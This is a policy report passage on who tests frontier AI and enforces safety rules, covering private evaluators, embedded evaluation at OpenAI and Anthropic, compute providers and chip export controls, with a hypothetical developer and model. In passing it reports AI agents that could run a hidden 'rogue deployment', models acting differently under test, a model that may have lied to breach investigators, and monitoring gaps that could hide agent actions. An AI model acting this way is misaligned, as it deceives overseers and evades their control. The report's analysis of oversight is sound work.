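Private evaluators have told governments things about frontier models that most governments couldn't have found out alone. They also recruit from the same small group of specialists as governments, and they can usually pay more. It is hard to say whether this has shrunk any public testing body, because the evidence is mostly a few well-known careers. The evaluators' findings are easier to trace, and under the recent agreements the developer usually gets the full version while officials may get only the public one.

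### Money, staff and pay

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. That is about seven times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre, though donors may spread the payments over several years. METR's website names its donors but gives no total, so the figure here comes from this secondhand profile.

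The British AI Security Institute is much better able to keep up. In 2025 it had annual funding of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff.

Some private evaluators are businesses. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can hack, and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Vals AI measures how well models do professional work such as legal research. The big accounting firms have far more staff, and several now sell checks on AI systems, but most of their people specialize in examining records and controls. They could probably tell whether Norfield followed its own procedures long before they could test whether Larch can break into a network.

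More funding does not quickly bring in more testers. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was still struggling to hire enough researchers after the new funding came in, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. An evaluator short of researchers has a strong reason to recruit from governments, as the aid organisation in Uganda did.

Evaluators can also outbid most governments. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, roughly the same as the $195,200 limit on the ordinary American federal pay scale. METR advertised some research posts at more than $400,000. Frontier developers often pay more than any of them, which reduces the evaluators' net effect on government staffing. If METR hires four testers from an agency in one year, but three of them were about to join developers anyway, the agency loses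 only one tester because of METR. The other three stay in work whose results the public can at least partly read.

People move between evaluators and government in both directions. Paul Christiano founded the organisation in which METR began, and in 2024 became head of safety at the American institute. Michael Chen went from METR to California's Office of Emergency Services. Conrad Stosz went the other way, from the American centre to Transluce, and the centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left for Anthropic. These cases show that evaluators can train future officials and hire former ones, but they don't show which effect is larger. To estimate that, a researcher would need to know where each tester worked before and after, which offers the tester turned down, and how long the agency took to fill the vacancy.

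The American centre would probably be weak even if no private evaluator existed, because Congress and the administration decide its budget and leadership. Private evaluators could still harm it somewhat by weakening the case for a bigger budget.

### Contracts, software and shared tests

Governments pay for some of the evaluators' work. The British institute donates to METR and partners with it, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR also belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. A government that pays for advice can learn from it if someone on its staff has time to work with the adviser.

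Some of the software that private evaluators use came from government. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, a free framework for running tests on AI models, and AI Engineer reports that METR's own system, Hawk, runs on it. An official who knows Inspect could therefore repeat a METR test fairly easily if METR gave her the tasks. Evaluators have good reason to keep some tasks secret, because a developer could train a model on them, but they could share those tasks with an agency in confidence.

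Government institutes and private evaluators also test the same models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had worked with the American and British institutes and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The nonprofit's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) records that outside assessors received early checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 as well as launch candidates. If the British institute and a private evaluator get different results, they can compare their methods and find out why, which a government without its own testers can't do.

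The evaluators' most useful contribution so far may be their findings about models that the public can't use. For its first report of this kind, covering February and March 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential facts about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing. Few governments could have learned this by testing products already on sale.

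According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose publicly. A legislator can learn a lot about the industry from the public report, but an official deciding whether one particular company is being careless would learn more from that company's private report.

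### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI developer, ideally with about the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a model just before its release isn't enough. Some of the worst dangers arise while the company is using the model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The ten-day test of Larch would have missed all three problems. Apollo Research hopes to do embedded evaluation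 itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its first point is supported by the July breach of Hugging Face, which involved a model OpenAI had not released.

Anthropic's scheme gives six METR researchers employee-level access. Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed this but disagreed about how much it would achieve. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that a large bank has whole teams of examiners.

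Bank examiners work for the regulator, so when one spends three years inside a bank, the regulator gains someone who understands that bank. If a METR researcher spends three years inside Anthropic, METR gains the expertise, and the government benefits only if she later joins it or tells it what she knows. Embedding could therefore widen the gap in expertise between evaluators and officials even as it improves the evaluations. A cheap remedy would be to give government staff one or two places on each evaluation team.

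### What OpenAI's agreements allow

OpenAI's agreements are narrower than Anthropic's. They followed a trial that ran from 21 July to 11 August. For the trial, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The researchers had deep access to internal code and documents and could talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood did not check the fixes.

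The new agreements last longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* announced a six-week project. The table compares their terms with the trial's.

| Assessment at OpenAI | Size | Subject | What the evaluators can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, July to August | Two researchers, three weeks | How OpenAI monitors its agents | A broad summary. OpenAI can redact it, and the evaluators can't independently disclose the redactions |
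| Apollo Research, announced in November | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Transluce, announced in November | Six weeks | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Findings, except those about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

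OpenAI received the full 61-page report from the summer trial. A government official would have seen only the summary, unless OpenAI or another agreement gave her more. Apollo's terms are a clear improvement, because a reader will at least know where the gaps are. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

METR's new work at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire, the fourth group, studies how models work internally, and its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. None of the four will check whether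 OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

Access to employees is the most disputed part. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing." Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

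Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps protect OpenAI from unverified gossip, and Apollo may say publicly that the company declined to confirm a point. But if an employee warns Apollo about a danger that isn't recorded in the files, the warning might never reach a government official.

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include giving the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security researchers give owners similar time because attackers can exploit a flaw that hasn't been repaired. But a government may need to know about the flaw before it is repaired. An evaluator could tell the responsible agency in confidence on the first day and tell the public after the repair,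 which would give officials practice in handling such reports.

### Who paid for the Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the July breach shows how an evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept free use of the companies' models. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use for this investigation, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

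The investigators needed an OpenAI model to do most of the reading because about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, three people working eight hours a day would have needed about 49 days to read them all, instead of six. A version of the same model had taken part in the breach, and the investigators said they couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them.

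METR could have afforded to pay for the credits, which were worth less than 1% of the $71 million it had reportedly raised, so the gift mattered less to METR than it would to a smaller group. METR depends far more on access. OpenAI decided whether to let METR in, first offered two days, and later extended the visit. METR published uncomfortable findings anyway, but a government can't base its enforcement on the assumption that a company will invite investigators back.

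A public agency with its own computers and a legal right to the files could have avoided some of these problems by using another company's model and staying for 49 days. But it would have needed investigators as good as METR's, and the American centre's budget would not pay for many of them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the breach. According to Mowshowitz, the company said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

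The three have since criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, with terms that make it easy for OpenAI to conceal what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he asked his colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and nobody had a good answer. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

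OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, since a company that lets outsiders see its most valuable secrets needs rules about who may tell them what. But the dismissals will probably still make other employees more careful around evaluators, and embedded evaluators lose much of their advantage if employees don't talk to them.

Public inspectors may be better placed than private evaluators to receive warnings from employees. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the Attorney General or to federal authorities, but it does not list private evaluators among the protected recipients. An employee could therefore be safer giving a warning to an official than to a private evaluator such as METR, though the warning would be useful only if the official understood it. Lawmakers could extend the protection to reports made to designated evaluators, but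 they would then have to define what employees may safely tell those evaluators.

### Pooled fees

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators, to avoid repeating what happened with credit ratings. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

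Pooled fees would help most with commercial evaluators. They would not help METR, which charges developers no fees but still needs their permission for access. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Only a right of access would remove that fear. In a September letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators proposed a more direct remedy than pooled fees. They urged developers to admit several groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff and full control over what it writes. If Norfield had to admit three groups, it would find it harder to punish one that embarrassed it.

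Ownership can also threaten independence. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. If the sale had gone ahead, one of the four evaluators would have belonged to the company it was assessing.

Making evaluations compulsory would solve the problem of access but could make them shallower. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Siegel-Singh's solution is for evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality. An agency with a few good testers could judge it better than most, because it could also see the confidential parts.

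### Mostly private audits under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues, whose 2026 paper defined the terms of AI auditing, want private auditors to do most of the work. They recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels as a baseline for all frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company says, and look at risks across the whole company.

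Each conclusion would come with conditions and would lapse when they no longer held. If Norfield changed Larch's safeguards a week after the audit, the finding that Larch rarely breaks into networks would lapse at once. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automatic monitoring between audits. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

One proposal would have a nonprofit supervise the auditors, like the board that inspects company auditors in the United States. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and could pay its staff more than the civil service does. The government would have the final say on its standards. But this design would put most of the people who can judge an AI audit outside the government, which would then be approving technical standards that few of its own staff could have written.

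Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain from more private auditing. These contributors also know more about the practical difficulties than almost anyone else. According to the paper, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

### When public bodies should test directly

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, would give governments more of the auditing work. They studied nine kinds of auditing, mostly American, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices and company accounts. For each, they looked at who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies did more where the potential harm to outsiders was great, the risk was uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking the company's claims was expensive, and also where a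 few companies dominated the market.

In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved at all three steps. For radio devices, private bodies collected and judged the evidence, and the government judged only those bodies.

Frontier AI looks much more like aviation by these standards. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in critical tests that use confidential information about a model or examine its internals. Private firms could audit a company's management and security, and run tests that only involve prompting a model and reading its answers. A government team would therefore study Larch's internals and a version of it without safeguards, while a private firm checked Norfield's locks and paperwork. Stein and colleagues also tell AI safety institutes to do audits partly to learn how, which is the most direct argument here for building capacity through practice.

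They describe who does the auditing in each industry and assume that an arrangement works well when it suits the industry's risks, but they did not test this. Aviation is their example of strong public involvement, yet the FAA missed the danger in the 737 MAX.

Stein and colleagues estimate, as a rough first approximation, that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing. The British institute, with 100 or more technical staff, is close to that range. If an employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the American centre's entire $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computers.

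### How a deadline can empty a mandatory review

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a stronger American centre. Every highly capable model would have to undergo a government evaluation before release, but the centre couldn't block the release. If the centre missed the legal deadline for finishing its evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that such a review binds developers only as far as the centre's capacity allows.

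Suppose the centre has three teams, each test takes one team four weeks, and the deadline is also four weeks. If five developers submit models in the same week, the centre tests three and the other two go on sale untested. Norfield could hold Larch back until a busy week if it was worried about the result.

Khan estimates that a draft House bill would give the centre about $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. Hiring 250 people at $250,000 each would leave $37.5 million for everything else. In her view, experts and secure facilities for classified work are expensive, while computing for the tests is comparatively cheap. OpenAI also wanted to let the centre hire faster, under rules like those for the government's semiconductor programme. Khan replies that this would not reduce the pay gap with industry. The centre would also have to recruit from the companies it tests, so it would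 need conflict-of-interest rules, which the proposal leaves out.

Khan also asks why private assessors should be the default. Governments usually license them because officials can't handle all the work, as with the hundreds of cloud services that sell to American federal agencies, but there are only about five frontier developers. She thinks government testers might be quicker to set up, harder for companies to influence, and closer to the classified information that some tests require. She accepts that private help may become necessary as models and internal uses multiply. Her argument is persuasive for the United States in principle, but it depends on Congress funding the testers, whereas METR has already found six people to send to Anthropic.

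OpenAI's plan would also override state laws, and Khan warns against doing this before the federal system works. Methods for measuring some of the risks don't exist yet, and the centre would develop them with the companies it evaluates. She suggests publishing the methods, having independent experts check them, and leaving the final wording to the government.

Khan suggests extending missed deadlines for a limited time instead of granting permission automatically. With four more weeks, the three teams in the example could test the remaining two models before anyone sold them. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, goes further by letting the government block or reverse a release. Developers would then lose money whenever the centre was short of staff, which would give them a reason to lobby for abolishing the review or for giving the centre a bigger budget. Airlines lobby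 for a bigger budget for their regulator when its bad grade stops them from adding flights.

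## Can compute providers enforce AI safety rules for governments?

Compute providers can notice a large training run and stop it, but they can't tell a government whether the resulting model is safe. They are therefore better suited to enforcing rules about who may use a lot of computing power than rules about what a model must not do. The United States has used them mainly to keep advanced chips away from China, while its plans to use them for AI safety have mostly lapsed or stalled.

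### The four roles

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers help regulators by securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. Suppose Norfield rents a data centre to train Larch. The provider would guard the building and the network to prevent theft of the model, and record how many chips Norfield used and when. It would check Norfield's identity and whether its use of the chips matched what it had told the government. If Norfield broke the rules, the provider could slow its work, cut it off or report it.

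Heim and colleagues want to keep verification separate from enforcement. The police may have good reason to cut off a customer whose records look normal, and a violation the provider finds may deserve only a fine.

| Role | Ordinary practice today | American law |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Good enough against opportunistic thieves, probably not against a foreign state's hackers | Covers health and defence data; apparently no special standard for hosting frontier models |
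| Keeping records | Routine, because providers have to bill customers | A 2023 executive order told companies to report their largest computing clusters; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Verifying | Providers collect names and payment details | Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers in 2024 and has apparently not finished the rule |
| Enforcing | Providers can suspend customers who break their contracts | Export controls and sanctions; no general duty to stop an unsafe training run |

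In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of an Israeli military intelligence unit's cloud storage and AI services after journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company had reviewed its own business records without opening the unit's files. It said the journalists had information that its privacy commitments prevented it from looking at. Microsoft could therefore enforce its terms within weeks, but it needed outsiders to tell it what the customer was doing.

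### What a provider can see

The 2023 executive order required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single multiplications or additions). Suppose Larch needs that many, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. On 100,000 chips it would last 29 days, and at $2 per chip-hour it would cost about $139 million, so a provider could hardly overlook it.

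The provider would be less certain whether Norfield had crossed the threshold. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days. That is about 130 million chip-hours, nearly twice as many as in the example, because their figures imply that each chip does about half as much useful work. A provider that knows only the chip-hours could therefore misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two. It could reduce this error by measuring how busy the chips were.

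None of these measurements would show whether Larch helps with cyberattacks. If Norfield trained a second model of the same size with much better safeguards, the provider's records would look almost the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that proposals count operations anyway because people understand the dangers too poorly to write the ideal rule, which would ban dangerous development directly. The proposals therefore use large training runs as a proxy for dangerous development.

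| Information | What the provider can see | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, payment details, internet addresses | Use a front company or false details |
| Chip-hours | Billing records | Split the work among several providers |
| Location | Where its own data centres are, and roughly where users log in | Disguise where the users are |
| Type of work | Power use and network traffic, which suggest whether the customer is training a model or running one | Change the pattern, at some cost in speed |
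| Purpose and safety | Little beyond what the customer declares | Make a false declaration |

Norfield could split the run by training Larch for about ten days at each of three providers and moving the unfinished model between them. Each provider would count about 24 million chip-hours, or 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the threshold. Heim and colleagues recommend watching the rate as well as the total, since a customer that uses 100,000 chips at once stands out even if it leaves after ten days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another proposal, in which providers send warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of the threshold. With a warning at 25%, all three providers would send one. No single provider could tell that the three warnings concerned the same model, so the government, or a body that receives all of the warnings, would have to make the connection.

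Software can help recognise training runs, but it makes mistakes. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which it identified types of AI work with 95% accuracy, and warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high. Suppose a provider runs 2,000 large jobs a year, including 20 training runs that it must report, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. The software would flag 19 of the 20 training runs and 99 other jobs, so officials would have to investigate 118 cases to find those 19.

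A provider could learn much more by reading customers' code and data. The big providers promise not to do this without permission unless the law requires it or they must do it to keep the system running. *Compute Monitoring*, a law journal article, points out that governments could require providers to look beyond usage records and disclose what they find. That would help catch a dangerous project, but it would also let a government read a company's trade secrets. Some newer chips may avoid this problem because they can prove a particular fact about a job, such as that Norfield ran a certain safety test, while keeping the rest secret.

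### Controls on models that are already running

Even a perfect count of training operations would not measure the capability a model gains after training. A developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try the same problem many times. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more computation when answering. The second model would fall below both the American threshold and the lower threshold of 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act.

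Ansari lists twenty controls on running models and finds that large companies already use the basic technology for fifteen of them commercially. The companies can measure how much each customer uses a model, trace requests to an account, limit the rate of use, restrict the regions where the model runs, and suspend it. If criminals started using Larch through a cloud service, the service could probably identify the accounts and close them the same day. That ability is more useful to a government worried about misuse than a record of how Norfield trained Larch months earlier.

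The count of fifteen overstates how ready the controls are, because a commercial product may be much less reliable than a regulator needs. For example, the location logs show the region to which a company sent a request but don't prove which chip answered it. Ansari rates none of the twenty controls as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Retraining a model can also remove its built-in safeguards, and cloud controls don't restrict people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

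Three of the four companies whose products Ansari examined (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) develop frontier models. When one of them reports on how people use its own model, no outsider is involved, and the government has much the same reason to check the report as it would have to check one written by Norfield.

### American rules on customers and chips

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The proposal also covered foreign resellers of their services, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Providers would have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that criminals or foreign states could use for cyberattacks. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024),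 and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even if Commerce finished the rule, it would not require anyone to report an American developer such as Norfield for training Larch.

In June 2026, two members of Congress proposed a weaker measure, a bill that would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department if they suspect a foreign adversary is misusing their services (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider could stay silent to keep a lucrative customer.

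The Chip Security Act would require companies to secure exported AI chips so that the US government can check whether anyone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's version does not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. The Commerce Department could choose among methods that include inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

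A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to answer a message from a trusted server, it can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

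Inspections would be easier to defeat. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random. A company that knew when the auditor was coming could borrow chips for the day. Gujarat's pollution trial used unannounced visits for much the same reason. The bill also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, and many more chips will have left the country by then.

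On 1 December, the bill was one of several chip measures that Congress might attach to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Party leaders in the House supported adding chip restrictions, but Legal 500 considered the defence bill's own future uncertain.

Nvidia has told customers that it will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. It also warned them about another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but not the Senate. This looks like private regulation in the shadow of hierarchy, where companies regulate themselves under the threat of legislation. The limit is still generous, because a data-centre company with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to one Chinese developer, which could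 then complete a run the size of Larch's in 59 days.

The government's own enforcement has been slow. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, report that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026. To find smugglers, a government needs information from chipmakers and cloud companies, and officials who can keep investigating when those companies would prefer them to stop.

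### American data centres abroad

A government keeps more control over computing power that its companies rent out than over chips that they sell. Heim and Egan explain in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a buyer can pass a chip on to someone else, whereas a cloud provider can block a country or a customer at any time. This control only works if the law specifies whom the provider must block.

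The Biden administration tried to set general conditions in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which regulated exports of advanced chips worldwide and set security requirements for some foreign data centres. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. However, it never properly repealed the rule, so it was still legally in effect in May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Commerce Department sent a new rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). Companies have therefore had to rely on individual export licences and guidance.

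A policy statement from May 2025 warned that cloud services for training Chinese companies' models might need a licence if the provider had "knowledge" of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to the research firm Kharon. That knowledge could come from public information or from the customer. The standard gave providers a reason not to ask about customers' plans, since a provider that investigates carefully has more to worry about than one that doesn't. On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule that tightens controls on renting advanced chips remotely through data centres in third countries. Mint reports that the Remote Access Security Act would give the department broader authority over such rentals.

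The best-known individual arrangement is between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, whose chairman was also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. American officials had worried about G42's links with Chinese companies, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. After consulting both governments, the companies also signed a binding agreement on security, export controls and customer checks. If G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London.

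Microsoft still needed American licences to bring in the chips. It says the first licences covered the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and that the Trump administration approved another 60,400 in September 2025. If all these chips worked together at 40% of their top speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 113 days. In November 2025 the Commerce Department also allowed G42 to buy advanced chips directly if it met security and reporting requirements.

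The rules governing Microsoft's arrangement with G42 are mostly American. Microsoft checks G42 and its customers, and the US Commerce Department supervises Microsoft through export licences. The rules are mainly meant to keep the technology from China and other unauthorised users. They would do little to stop an approved customer from training a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi, because export officials would check who the customer was and where the chips were, not how the model behaved.

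The Emirates may still learn a good deal from G42, whose staff get practice in running secure data centres and screening customers. The government could easily draw on that experience because of its close ties to the company. If it later wanted to know who was training large models on its territory, it would have records and people who understood them, though it would still need testers to judge the models. A country that only leased land and electricity to Microsoft would learn much less, and would depend on decisions in Washington about whether its data centres could get new chips. No study seems to have measured what Emirati officials have learned so far.

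### What happened when banks had to report their customers

Many proposals for compute providers copy the rules against money laundering. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies do the same with suspicious requests for computing power. The banking rules led governments to create financial intelligence units, which receive the reports, compare those from different banks and pass the useful ones to investigators. International standards now require every country to have such a unit, and more than 170 units belong to the Egmont Group, a network for sharing information. An outsider tends to strengthen a government when its work, like the banks' reports, is of little use until officials act on it.

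The units also received far more reports than they could use. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The economist Előd Takáts explained in a 2011 article how fines can cause this. Banks see the transactions, and the government relies on their reports to decide what to investigate. If it fines a bank heavily for not reporting a criminal payment, the bank will report payments that are barely suspicious, and officials can no longer tell which reports to take seriously.

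Suppose a report costs the bank $100 and the fine for missing a criminal payment is $10,000. The bank saves money by reporting any payment with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $1 million, that threshold falls to 0.01%. At the extreme, the bank reports everything and officials can't tell which payments it found suspicious. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would report only the payments they thought worth the fee.

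His solution has its own risk, because some banks neglect their duty even when the possible fines are enormous. The US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for systemic failures in its customer checks. The Justice Department found that for several years the bank had not automatically monitored most of its transactions, by value.

A duty to report on frontier AI should produce fewer useless reports, as long as it covers only very large customers. An agency could probably read every report about a run above 10²⁵ operations. But if providers also had to report every job that looked odd, the false alarms would soon return. Under the voluntary bill of June 2026, by contrast, providers may report too little because they face no penalty for not reporting.

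Banks also responded to the rules by leaving small markets. Large international banks hold accounts for foreign banks so that those banks' customers can send money abroad. The number of these relationships fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, and Caribbean and Pacific islands were among the places that lost the most. Banks left partly because profits were low and partly because of the cost of checking customers in countries that brought in little business. A cloud provider could make the same calculation about the island state of 300,000 people. If it blocked the whole country to avoid a compliance bill, the electricity company would lose access to Larch even though nobody there had broken a rule.

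### Providers that own or fund developers

Norfield rents its chips from an unrelated company, but many leading developers don't. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, when OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By then Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which uses Amazon's data centres, and Google also owned part of Anthropic.

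Heim and colleagues warn that such ties create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both companies profit from rapid progress. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. If stopping a dangerous training run had reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, Microsoft would have lost $1.35 billion on its shares, nearly ten times the $139 million in rent from the run in the Larch example. An unrelated provider would lose only the rent, though that may be enough to make it hesitate to stop the run.

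A provider may also be too eager to enforce the rules against a rival. Google sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it. If the law required Google to monitor Anthropic's training, Google could learn roughly when the next model was coming. A power to suspend the training would be even more tempting to misuse. The provider's monitoring staff could report to the government and be forbidden to share what they learn with colleagues who build models. A customer would also need a quick appeal to someone outside the provider, because a wrongful suspension of even two weeks could seriously delay a month-long training run.

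Heim and colleagues suggest further safeguards, including licences for providers, protection for whistleblowers, spot checks by officials, and limits on the closest partnerships. Most of these would require more public staff, but there are few enough large providers to make this manageable.

Where a developer owns its data centre, officials would need another record to compare with the developer's account. A promising source is the power company, which has no stake in the model and would have a record of the electricity used. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts for the 29 days of Larch's training.

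## Can international bodies enforce AI safety rules and leave countries more capable?

The European Union is the only international body that can demand changes to a frontier model, fine its developer and take the model off its market. It uses these powers on behalf of 27 countries, most of which could not test such models alone. Elsewhere, governments have set up institutes that can examine a model but can't act on what they find, and a global body has only been proposed. Researchers have mapped the laws and mandates but haven't yet measured whether national officials have become more capable, so the claims about capacity below are mostly inference.

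### What the EU's AI Office does for the member states

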